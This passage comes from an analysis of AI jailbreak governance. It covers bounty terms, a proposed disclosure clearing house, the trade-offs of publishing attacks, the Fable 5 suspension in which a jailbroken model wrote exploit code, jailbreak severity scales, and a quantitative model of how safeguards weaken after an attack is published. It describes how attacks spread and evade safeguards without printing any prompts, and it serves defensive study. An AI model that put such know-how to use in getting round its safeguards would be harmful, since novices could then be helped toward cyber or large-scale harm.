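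Their second complaint is that the companies grade the reports themselves. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric and alone decides which jailbreaks qualify. A participant who disagrees with the grade can't appeal to anyone else or publish the evidence for others to judge. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. He reports that companies still dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI might get more work or influence if developers relied more on outside testers, but its staff are also among the few people who have dealt with many developers.

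These terms appear to put some skilled people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe mostly critical reactions to the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a technology forum. One commenter said the subject was well within his interests but that signing a confidentiality agreement was too much to ask. A few comments are weak evidence about how many good testers stay away. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how many people it accepted and how many of them declined to sign.

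Someone outside the bounty programmes can still report a jailbreak to Anthropic. As of January 2026, the company offered a public form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, and its software policy gives an email address for jailbreaks of any kind. The two writers therefore overstate the problem when they say that such a person has nowhere to disclose a dangerous biology jailbreak safely to a developer. Their criticism holds better for the other companies, and for finders who want payment, a known deadline or permission to publish.

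### A clearing house for jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that each company could make now. Confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected companies. Companies would publish grading rules detailed enough for a biologist or security specialist to apply, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. Programmes would run all year and cover many kinds of harm. Companies would also share jailbreak data and fixes with one another.

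A longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearing house would check the researcher's identity, have outside specialists grade the output by a common standard, and tell all the affected companies and the relevant parts of government at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty funded by the companies, and release figures on how many jailbreaks were found in each model and how long they took to fix.

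The clearing house would solve the problem of the three companies with different response times, because one body would set a single deadline and a company that missed it would show up in the figures. But it would also hold working attacks on every leading model, so it would attract thieves, and a leak by its staff would be a serious danger. It could reduce that risk by deleting harmful outputs after grading and storing the prompts separately, but it would still need to send each prompt to several companies. Nobody can fix the copies of open-weight models that people already have, so the clearing house would also have to decide whether an embargo on an attack against one should ever end.

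Parts of such a system exist. In July 2026, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source program that passes reports of AI flaws to CERT's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those companies can therefore warn one another about a jailbreak without the finder's help, but they don't publish how often they do. Anthropic has also agreed to join a US government clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, set up under an executive order of June 2026. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which these bodies could use to grade reports of cyber jailbreaks.

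### Publishing or withholding an attack

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak often has to decide what to do before any of these institutions is ready. Publishing it makes the attack available to every novice but pushes the company to act quickly. Reporting it privately avoids giving it to novices, but protects people only if the company acts and nobody else has found the same attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finder publishes an attack, 5,000 people copy it, and the company blocks it in three days. That gives 15,000 person-days of access. If the finder instead reports it privately, the company takes 60 days to block it. There is a 30% chance that a private group of 50 already has the attack, so the expected total is 0.3 × 50 × 60, or 900 person-days. Private reporting is far better in this case, and would remain better for nearly three years even if the company did nothing.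 But if the 30% chance is that a seller with 2,000 customers has the attack, the expected total grows by 600 person-days each day, and private reporting becomes the worse choice after 25 days.

Counting person-days also gives every user equal weight. Many of the 5,000 would be curious people who try the attack once and forget it, while a group that keeps an attack private is more likely to have a use for it. An attack that stays secret and unfixed is therefore more dangerous than the totals suggest. Publication can also do harm beyond the three days, because people who have seen the technique can adapt it after the company blocks the original.

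The chance that someone else has already found a given jailbreak varies widely between models. FAR.AI's random search broke Grok 4.5 many times with mostly public techniques, so anyone with a similar tool could probably find a universal jailbreak for it. Keeping one secret protects people only from novices who can't run such a search. The same search found nothing for Claude Fable 5, so a universal jailbreak for that model would be a rare discovery, and keeping it secret would protect people for longer.

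Someone who finds an attack on a well-defended model therefore has the most reason to report it privately, and Anthropic and OpenAI accept such reports. If the model is poorly defended, others have probably found a similar attack and the company may not reply, so publishing is more tempting, as it was for Pliny after several companies ignored his private reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as an example of what can happen when a company threatens researchers or breaks its promises to them.

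Someone who finds a jailbreak can also publish the result without the method, as FAR.AI did with its leaderboard. This puts public pressure on a company that is slow to fix the problem, without giving novices a prompt to paste. Attackers still learn which models are easiest to break, and the pressure may fade if nobody outside the company can check whether it has fixed anything. An independent tester could rerun the attack a few months later and publish only whether it still works.

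## Rating a jailbreak's severity, and the Fable 5 suspension

People who agree that a jailbreak works can still disagree about how much it matters. In June 2026, all Claude Fable 5 users lost access for almost three weeks because of such a disagreement. Anthropic, and then the Frontier Model Forum, later published scales for rating a jailbreak's severity.

### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would therefore give the public something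 close to Mythos 5.

Within three days, the US government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, officials also heard that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model.

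On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. It used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, and CNAS says this was their first use against an AI model. The order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

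Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need their own checks on users' nationality. OpenAI held back the public release of GPT-5.6 and staggered the rollout instead. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests that the suspension may have frightened the company.

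On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had produced "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier Anthropic had trained against Amazon's technique. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the older Opus 4.8 handles it.

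The parties agree on that sequence, but not on why the order was necessary. In CNAS's account, Commerce acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model down. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Anthropic called the suspension a misunderstanding. During the talks, Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had only "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. Those statements are compatible, since a credible partner can report a narrow jailbreak, and the partner's reputation doesn't show how much harm the jailbreak could do.

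The government's technical findings are known mostly through Anthropic, which reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says CAISI verified that the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, a claim Anthropic's own post does not make. In public, Lutnick said only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

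### Whether the output was uplift

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave Amazon's researchers nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere. It reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is the most important example because it is open-weight, so a suspension could not have removed it.

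If that is right, there was no uplift, and Fable 5 had done work that Anthropic calls routine and defensive. Techzine agrees that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, though it admits it knows very little about the specifics.

The comparison used a task that weak models could already do, a weakness Brown and colleagues also found in other tests of uplift. Anthropic compared the outputs in Amazon's report, while the government had to consider what else the technique might produce. Trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find would have been more informative. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it doesn't describe such a test. It also doesn't say whether the other models needed special prompting, though this matters less for the open-weight Kimi K2.7.

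Anthropic also explains the episode by how it sets its classifiers, which block many probably harmless requests so that a harmful request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in this margin, while a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

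The exploit demonstration fits that description less well than the list of vulnerabilities does. After the redeployment, Anthropic published rules that put finding flaws other models can also find in a low-risk category, much of which falls inside the margin. The rules put developing exploits in a high-risk category that Fable 5 is meant to block, because attackers can use exploits as readily as defenders can. Code that demonstrates one exploit seems to belong in the high-risk category even if Haiku 4.5 could have written it. The classifier therefore probably missed something it was built to stop, although the miss may have done no harm.

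Evidence also suggests that Fable 5 was easier to break than the phrase "no universal jailbreaks" implies. CNAS, citing the model's safety documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. CNAS doesn't call that jailbreak universal, so its report doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim. But it does mean that expert testers could keep the model misbehaving through a long task, which an unskilled user would need if they wanted an agent to do the work for them.

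### Anthropic's four axes

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a common measure of jailbreak severity, and in July it published an early draft of one. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain, the draft's term for uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or for help that speeds experts up a great deal, with severe consequences if misused. A jailbreak that produces many answers but only a few that work scores lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick them out. Breadth is how many different targets and types of attack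 the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponization is how much effort and skill an attacker who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique. One that is already public gets full marks for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets zero.

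The last two axes together measure how easily an attack reaches unskilled people, because a novice has to find the technique and then make it work without knowing much about language models. Anthropic also separates subject skill from attack skill. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using models, and a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

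The scale works less well for novices on its first axis, capability gain. It compares a jailbreak with existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit frameworks, and a beginner may be unable to use most of them. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 carry out attacks that any professional could already carry out with free software, it would score low on this axis, even though it could turn thousands of beginners into working attackers. People such as bandcampro, whose model did nearly all the technical work in his frauds, benefit from that kind of help.

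Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but never lower. Anthropic's reason is that the sum can understate the danger. For example, a jailbreak that finds one new, critical flaw in software that millions of organisations run scores nothing for breadth and might be unreliable, yet that one output could justify an emergency response. Assessors can also raise the level when the weakness will take a long time to fix, or when an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another known one. The rule also stops a company from arguing a high total down, though Anthropic doesn't mention this advantage.

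A company can still argue about capability gain before the scores are totaled. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would have received that rating on Anthropic's account. The government could have used the same scale, disputed Anthropic's comparison with other models, and reached a much higher rating.

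### A rating that falls by itself

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, would be rated severe. The same result today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the jailbreak adds no capability.

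Such a drop can take much less than five years. If open-weight models catch up at hacking as quickly as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, a jailbreak that scores high in June could score zero by December, even if the developer has done nothing about it. A rating is therefore informative only if it is dated.

A lower rating doesn't mean attackers have become less dangerous, so a government worried about attacks on hospitals would need to watch the baseline as well as the ratings.

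The draft also leaves open to debate what belongs in the baseline. Anthropic counts other, weaker models. If it also counted other companies' jailbroken models, the cheap universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 would matter a great deal. The company with the weakest safeguards would set the baseline for everyone, and jailbreaks of its rivals' models would score lower.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

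In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers jailbreaks of cyber safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

| Axis | Anthropic's draft: lowest and highest | Forum's version: 0 and 3 |
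|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools; expert-level output with severe consequences | Nothing beyond existing tools and models; about as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Breadth, or capability scope | One vulnerability; many tasks and types of attack | One action or target; at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Skilled prompting and many retries; works on the first or second try | Experts must steer it; a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
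| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; already public | Heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure; anyone can look it up |

The Forum groups the first two scores as severity and the last two as likelihood, then adds the two parts to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest, according to Tom's Hardware, so an easy, well-known jailbreak that adds no capability can't earn a high rating. A company should still address a jailbreak that scores zero, but ordinary measures, such as usage policies and standard security ratings, are enough. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak for flooding a website with traffic, which adds little because criminals already sell that service. It would score higher if the model could do the job better than those services.

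The top score for capability gain has changed more than the others. In Anthropic's draft, it depends on how much the output helps an expert, while in the Forum's version it depends on how close the jailbroken model comes to the same model without safeguards. The Forum's test directly accounts for the jailbreak tax, so a jailbreak that made the model's answers much worse would not get the top score.

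The Forum's 0-to-3 scores make it easy to follow one jailbreak as it spreads. Suppose a professional team spends heavily to find a technique that gives it nearly the full ability of an unguarded model, for both finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. The technique works only when an expert steers the conversation, and the team keeps it secret. Later the technique leaks onto a public website, and then somebody builds it into a script that a beginner can run.

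| Score | Team keeps it private | Method appears online | Script appears online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The severity half stays at 6 because the model gives the same help to anyone who gets through. The likelihood half rises from 0 to 3 to 6. Anthropic's discoverability score would go from zero to the maximum when the method leaked, and its score for ease of weaponization would rise with the script.

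Posting the script helps novices more than posting the method, though each adds three points. In the middle column, a beginner can read about the technique and still not make it work. The number of people able to use it might grow from five to 50 when the method is posted, and to 5,000 when the script is. Adding the scores can't show that difference. Multiplying them would be worse because the private jailbreak would rate zero, which is why Guru and colleagues added theirs.

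Anthropic's rule for secret techniques can also give the same jailbreak two conflicting scores. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential scores zero for discoverability, while one so easy to find that it is effectively public gets the maximum score. Both apply to a jailbreak that a researcher reports privately but that a random search would also find with little compute. In such cases, the assessor should use the higher score.

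### Lessons from software severity scores

Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and has been the usual standard for nearly two decades. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that CVSS gave companies a common language but misled them about which flaws to fix first. CVSS scores describe how bad a flaw could be in theory, and leave out whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer is reachable. The newsletter cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, and reports that the US cybersecurity agency has dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines.

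A newer system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that it can help organisations reduce the same amount of risk with an eighth of the effort. The likelihood half of the jailbreak scales measures how easy an attack would be, not how many people are using it. Companies that host models could measure use better than software makers can, because once they recognise a jailbreak they can count the accounts that submit it. Anthropic could report that number alongside the rating.

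Neither scale accounts for what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same jailbreak does little harm in a customer-service chatbot but could do a great deal in an agent that controls a company's servers, as Resilient Cyber points out. Microsoft similarly advises judging incidents by their consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone, Kumari reports in *Explained*. A developer rating a jailbreak for thousands of customers can't know all their set-ups, so each customer would have to adjust the rating. Resilient Cyber notes that most organisations never adjusted their CVSS scores in this way.

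The severity rating also leaves out how many models a jailbreak works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scoring method modelled on CVSS, rates a tactic higher the more models and companies it affects. That would help an outside body decide whom to warn, but it is less useful to a company rating its own model.

CNAS proposes that governments rate jailbreaks on four axes. Universality resembles breadth, and unlocks resembles capability gain. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Neither company scale measures depth directly, although a novice who can't do the technical work gains most from a jailbreak that lasts through the whole task. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, and it ranks a published prompt above a published technique. Diffusion reflects the difference between the leaked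 method and the script more closely than the Forum's ease of discovery does.

### Who does the scoring

The newsletter Resilient Cyber objects that the companies whose models are being assessed also write and maintain the scale, much as if software vendors rated their own flaws. It would prefer a body such as OWASP to maintain the scale. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security and is developing its own scoring system for AI, and the newsletter's writer discloses being a founding member of that project. Techzine more bluntly describes Anthropic's draft as a bid to write rules for the whole industry.

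Moving the scale to the Forum only partly addresses this. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon's researchers reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, so members have an interest in scrutinising one another, and a scale that six competitors accept is harder for any one of them to skew. But all six benefit if ratings are low. The group also excludes SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the largest number of universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests.

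Who applies the severity scale matters more than the scale itself, because most of the argument will be about capability gain. FAR.AI reports that developers already dispute how severe its discoveries are, and they could still dispute ratings on a shared scale. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models from across the industry and rate the result. This would have provided an independent check of Anthropic's claim about the eight other models. But the government would still have had an interest in the rating, since a low one for the Amazon jailbreak would have made its own order look excessive.

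A rating also has to lead to action. Anthropic promises to begin emergency measures immediately for the most severe class, for example when attackers are using a jailbreak to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, but its published outline sets no deadlines for the levels below. CNAS suggests responses that grow with the risk, starting with patching the jailbreak, then limiting access to people with verified identities, and finally shutting off public access. In June, the Commerce Department went almost straight to the final step, and Anthropic's inability to check users' nationality led to a full shutoff of public access.

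## Modelling how safeguards weaken after an attack is published

A severity rating describes a jailbreak as it was when assessed, but the harm that follows also depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working, how many people attempt something dangerous, and how many of them would otherwise have given up. Clymer and colleagues built a mathematical model that combines these factors, and used it to simulate what happens when a universal jailbreak appears while an assistant is in public use. They count only serious misuse attempts by novices, meaning that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route.

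### The uplift model

In the model, AI assistance and safeguards affect a novice's chance of success only by changing how quickly he makes progress. An AI assistant speeds him up, and safeguards slow him down again. The longer he works on a project, the more likely he is to succeed. But most people abandon a long project at some point, so fewer finish when safeguards slow everyone down.

| Input | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
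|---|---|---|
| a | Misuse attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Damage from one successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | Persistence: the share of attackers who stop after t days | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t days with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after t days with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's dangerous abilities |
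| Q | Requests a novice makes per day to an assistant without safeguards | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Evasion cost: total time spent getting past safeguards for r requests | Red team |

To estimate how long it takes to evade the safeguards, each red-team member tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each tester's results give a curve of requests answered against time spent. The developer doesn't ban the testers, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds time based on a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account. It then combines the testers' curves into one smooth curve and extends it beyond the period they tested.

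Four equations turn these inputs into an estimate of risk. The first puts their definition of uplift into symbols, where R_post is the risk with the safeguarded assistant and R_none the risk without any:

U = R_post − R_none  (1)

Each of those risks is an average over attackers who persist for different lengths of time:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt  (2)

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt  (3)

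The integral multiplies the chance of success after each length of time by the share of attackers who stop then, and adds up the results. If half of all attackers stop after 20 days with a 1% chance of success, and the other half stop after 60 days with a 5% chance, the integral is 3%. Multiplying that by the number of attempts per year gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying again by the damage from each success gives the risk.

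The paper appears to print Equation 2 with p_pre in place of p_none. This must be a slip, because R_none is the risk when nobody has the assistant, and the paper defines p_none but would otherwise never use it. The printed version would also make uplift zero or negative for every assistant, however dangerous, because uplift would equal the risk from the assistant with safeguards minus the risk from the same assistant without them.

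The remaining unknown is p_post, the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant. Equation 4 derives it from the unguarded curve:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)  (4)

A novice who needs r answers from an unguarded assistant takes r/Q days to get and use them. Safeguards add E(r) days to this time but don't change his chance of success once he has used the r answers. They therefore stretch the curve of his chance of success over time to the right without changing its height.

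Equation 4 stretches the curve too far when getting past the safeguards takes longer than finding the information elsewhere. In that case p_post falls below p_none and uplift becomes negative, which would mean that releasing the assistant had made the world safer. In reality the novice would go back to search engines, so a developer should treat a negative result as zero.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attempt needs 100 answers, and a novice takes 0.2 days to get and use each one from an unguarded assistant. Evading safeguards adds 0.5 days per answer, for a total of 0.7. Finding the same information without the assistant takes 0.9 days per answer. The attempt therefore takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant, 70 with a guarded one and 90 with none.

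Suppose also that persistence is exponential with a mean of 30 days, so a novice has the same chance of giving up each day however long he has been working. The chance that he is still working after t days is then e^(−t/30), which is 0.51 at 20 days and 0.10 at 70 days. The 50 days of evasion time account for the whole difference, since e^(−50/30) is about 0.19 and 0.19 × 0.51 is 0.10.

Suppose a public attack restores full speed for the last three days of every 30, after which the developer blocks it. A novice who starts on the first day of a cycle collects about 39 answers in the 27 slow days and 15 more in the three fast ones. By day 57 he has 92. The attack then works again, and he finishes about a day and a half later. His chance of lasting that long is 0.14. If the attack works for the last 15 days of every 30, he finishes after 32.5 days and his chance is 0.34. Starting on a different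 day of the cycle changes either chance by at most 0.02.

To turn the chances into risk, suppose there are 20 attempts a year and one in ten novices who get all 100 answers then succeeds.

| Situation | Days needed | Chance of lasting | Expected successes per year | Uplift, in successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | none |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
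| Safeguards always work | 70 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Public attack works 3 days in 30 | 58.6 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Public attack works 15 days in 30 | 32.5 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

An attack that works a tenth of the time roughly doubles the uplift, even though it raises the chance of lasting only from 0.10 to 0.14. Half of the risk with working safeguards would exist without the assistant, so a small increase in total risk is a proportionally large increase in the assistant's contribution.

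The example also assumes that every novice gets the public attack as soon as it appears. If only some find it, the result depends on how many. If a tenth of novices obtain an attack that nobody ever blocks, and the rest never hear of it, the average chance of lasting is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.51, or 0.14, the same as when everybody has the attack for three days in 30. A developer that measures only how fast it patches could therefore miss a small group whose unblocked attack does as much damage as a briefly available one that everybody has.

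### A universal jailbreak in mid-deployment

Clymer and colleagues' "what if" simulation models a sudden and permanent failure of safeguards. Attempts start on random dates across the simulated period. Each novice follows the guarded curve until a universal jailbreak appears, then moves to the point on the unguarded curve with the same chance of success and continues along that curve. For each day, the simulation adds up the chances of success, allowing for people who have given up, and converts the total into an annual risk. The published plot combines many such runs.

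In the example run, the risk rises for many months after release, because at first nobody has had the assistant long enough to make much progress. It then levels off as new attempts replace those that end. When the jailbreak appears, the risk climbs steeply, crosses the developer's threshold three months later, and settles at a higher level. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a developer who can correct the problem within one month has enough time.

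The three-month delay comes from one set of example inputs, and they describe their work as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Their pseudo-code, an outline of the program in near-ordinary language, also seems to contain an error. It adds a novice's chance of success before the jailbreak to a later figure that already includes it. If the plot came from code with the same error, the plot overstates the risk after the jailbreak, and the correct delay under those inputs would be longer than three months.

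Other inputs can remove the delay. In the invented example, a novice who is 35 days into his project has 50 answers and needs 35 more days, or only ten once a permanent universal jailbreak appears. Everyone works 3.5 times as fast, so the number of people finishing each day immediately rises to 3.5 times its old level. It keeps rising for 20 days, to about 18 times the old level, because far fewer of the people who started shortly before the jailbreak give up before finishing. Then it drops to about five times the old level and stays there. During those 20 days, about nine times as many attempts succeed as usual.

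The surge comes at once because novices in the example succeed as soon as they get their last answer. If they all needed another 60 days of laboratory work after that, the surge would come 60 days later and be smaller, because more of them would have given up.

That delay would not give the developer 60 extra days to act. Blocking the jailbreak on day 30 would slow only the people still asking questions, because those who already have all their answers no longer need the assistant. The developer has to respond before users get their answers, which can be long before any harm appears. Clymer and colleagues' version avoids this problem by spreading requests over the whole project, so a fix slows everyone who has not yet finished. They acknowledge that a one-month response is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

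### Assumptions that publication can break

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and three more behind the simulation. They say some of the six are false, but that a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. Several of the assumptions are harder to defend once an attack is public.

They assume a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly, and that the jailbreak changes neither the number nor the timing. Yet AISI, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the same paper, expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to increase during deployment. Many of those people will have no harmful purpose, but a widely reported jailbreak could also give someone the idea of attempting harm. Suppose publicity doubles the attempts in the example from 20 to 40 a year, with the attack working three days in 30. Uplift rises from 0.18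 successes a year to 0.47. The extra 20 attempts don't belong in R_none, because those people would not have tried without the assistant. A developer that used 40 in both terms would get 0.37 and understate the effect.

People attracted by publicity may also be less determined. If they give up after ten days on average, fewer than 1% would last through a project that takes more than 50 days. Publicity therefore matters most when it reaches people who were already committed, or when the attack works long enough for people to finish a project quickly.

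A novice can also get around a short exposure window by collecting answers while the attack works and using them later. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice makes a fixed number of requests each day and gains nothing from making more. If asking instead takes only a tenth of the 0.2 days per answer, and using the answer takes the rest, a novice who starts on the first day of the cycle reaches the window with 39 answers. He asks his remaining 61 questions in little more than a day and works through the replies after the developer has blocked the attack. He finishes on day 39, and his chance of lasting that long is 0.27, compared with 0.14 under the original assumption. A novice who starts on the day the attack appears can collect all his answers at once, and his chance is 0.51, the same as without safeguards.

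Whether people can ask all their questions in advance depends on the project. In the laboratory, the next question often depends on why the last step failed, so nobody can ask it in advance. Clymer and colleagues suppose that experts judge a novice unable to benefit from more than three answers a day. Their hypothetical developer therefore patches a jailbreak after every three answers a tester gets, or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, so that a tester who finds a universal jailbreak can't use it to answer the whole set of questions in an afternoon. The limit of three is much less plausible for writing malicious software, and even less plausible when an agent does the work and can use each answer within seconds.

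Separate attacks may also overlap. If new public attacks appear at random, *n* per day, and each works for *w* days, then at least one of them is working for a share of the time equal to

1 − e^(−*nw*)

If one attack appears each month and works for three days, a working jailbreak is available about 10% of the time. With seven attacks a month, the figure is about 50%, even though the developer patches each one just as quickly. Since *n* and *w* appear only as a product, halving the number of new attacks has the same effect as halving the time to block them. Attacks that overlap do less damage than attacks that follow one another, because two working jailbreaks are little more use to a novice than one. The worst case for a developer is a series of variants in which each appears as soon as the last stops working. People who adapt blocked prompts tend to produce such a series.

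Safeguards also protect much less against harms that need few answers. In the example, they multiply the chance that someone persists by e^(−0.5*r*/30), where *r* is the number of answers needed. This factor is 0.19 for 100 answers, 0.85 for ten and 0.97 for two, so nearly everyone who needs two answers will put up with the one day of jailbreaking. Most projects that need so few answers also take less than two weeks, so they don't count as attempts in the model.

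A developer who puts the average evasion cost into Equation 4 can also underestimate the risk. Clymer and colleagues treat this cost as a random quantity because some people find a jailbreak much sooner than others. Suppose half of all novices need ten days to get past the safeguards for 100 requests and the other half need 90. The average is still 50 days. About 72% of the quick half survive their ten days, while about 5% of the slow half survive their 90. The overall chance of finishing is 0.20, twice the 0.10 that the average gives.

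Differences in persistence among novices have a similar effect. Suppose nine in ten novices give up after ten days on average, while the tenth keeps going for an average of 210 days. The overall mean is still 30 days, but safeguards cut the chance of finishing by a factor of three, from 0.21 to 0.07, instead of five as before. Safeguards work by discouraging people, so they have little effect on groups that don't get discouraged, such as the Boko Haram units that had trainers to help them when a model refused.

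Some assumptions understate the danger, but others may overstate it. The simulation treats a jailbroken assistant as if it had never had safeguards, although some jailbreaks make answers worse and account bans may continue. It also assumes that every novice gets the jailbreak on the same day.

### Evidence from software flaws

Computer security has several decades of records on how quickly attacks spread after publication. In *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000), Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh divide the life of a software flaw into birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. They observe that exploiting a new flaw takes moderate skill at first, but that people with little or no skill can do it after scripting, when somebody has turned the attack into a program or a simple recipe.

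They tested this account on the three flaws with the most incidents in the CERT Coordination Center's records between 1996 and 1999. One was in phf, a small program that let website visitors look up names and telephone numbers. Another, in IMAP mail servers, turned out to be two flaws, which the records mostly do not distinguish. The third was in BIND, which translates internet names into numerical addresses.

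| Flaw | Disclosed | First known script | Reported break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| phf | 5 February 1996 | June 1996 | Rose sharply from August 1996 and continued until November 1998 |
| IMAP, first flaw | 2 March 1997 | 1 May 1997 | Continued for a year or more, counting both IMAP flaws |
| IMAP, second flaw | 10 July 1998 | 16 July 1998 | Included in the row above |
| BIND | 8 April 1998 | Almost two months later | Continued for about six months |

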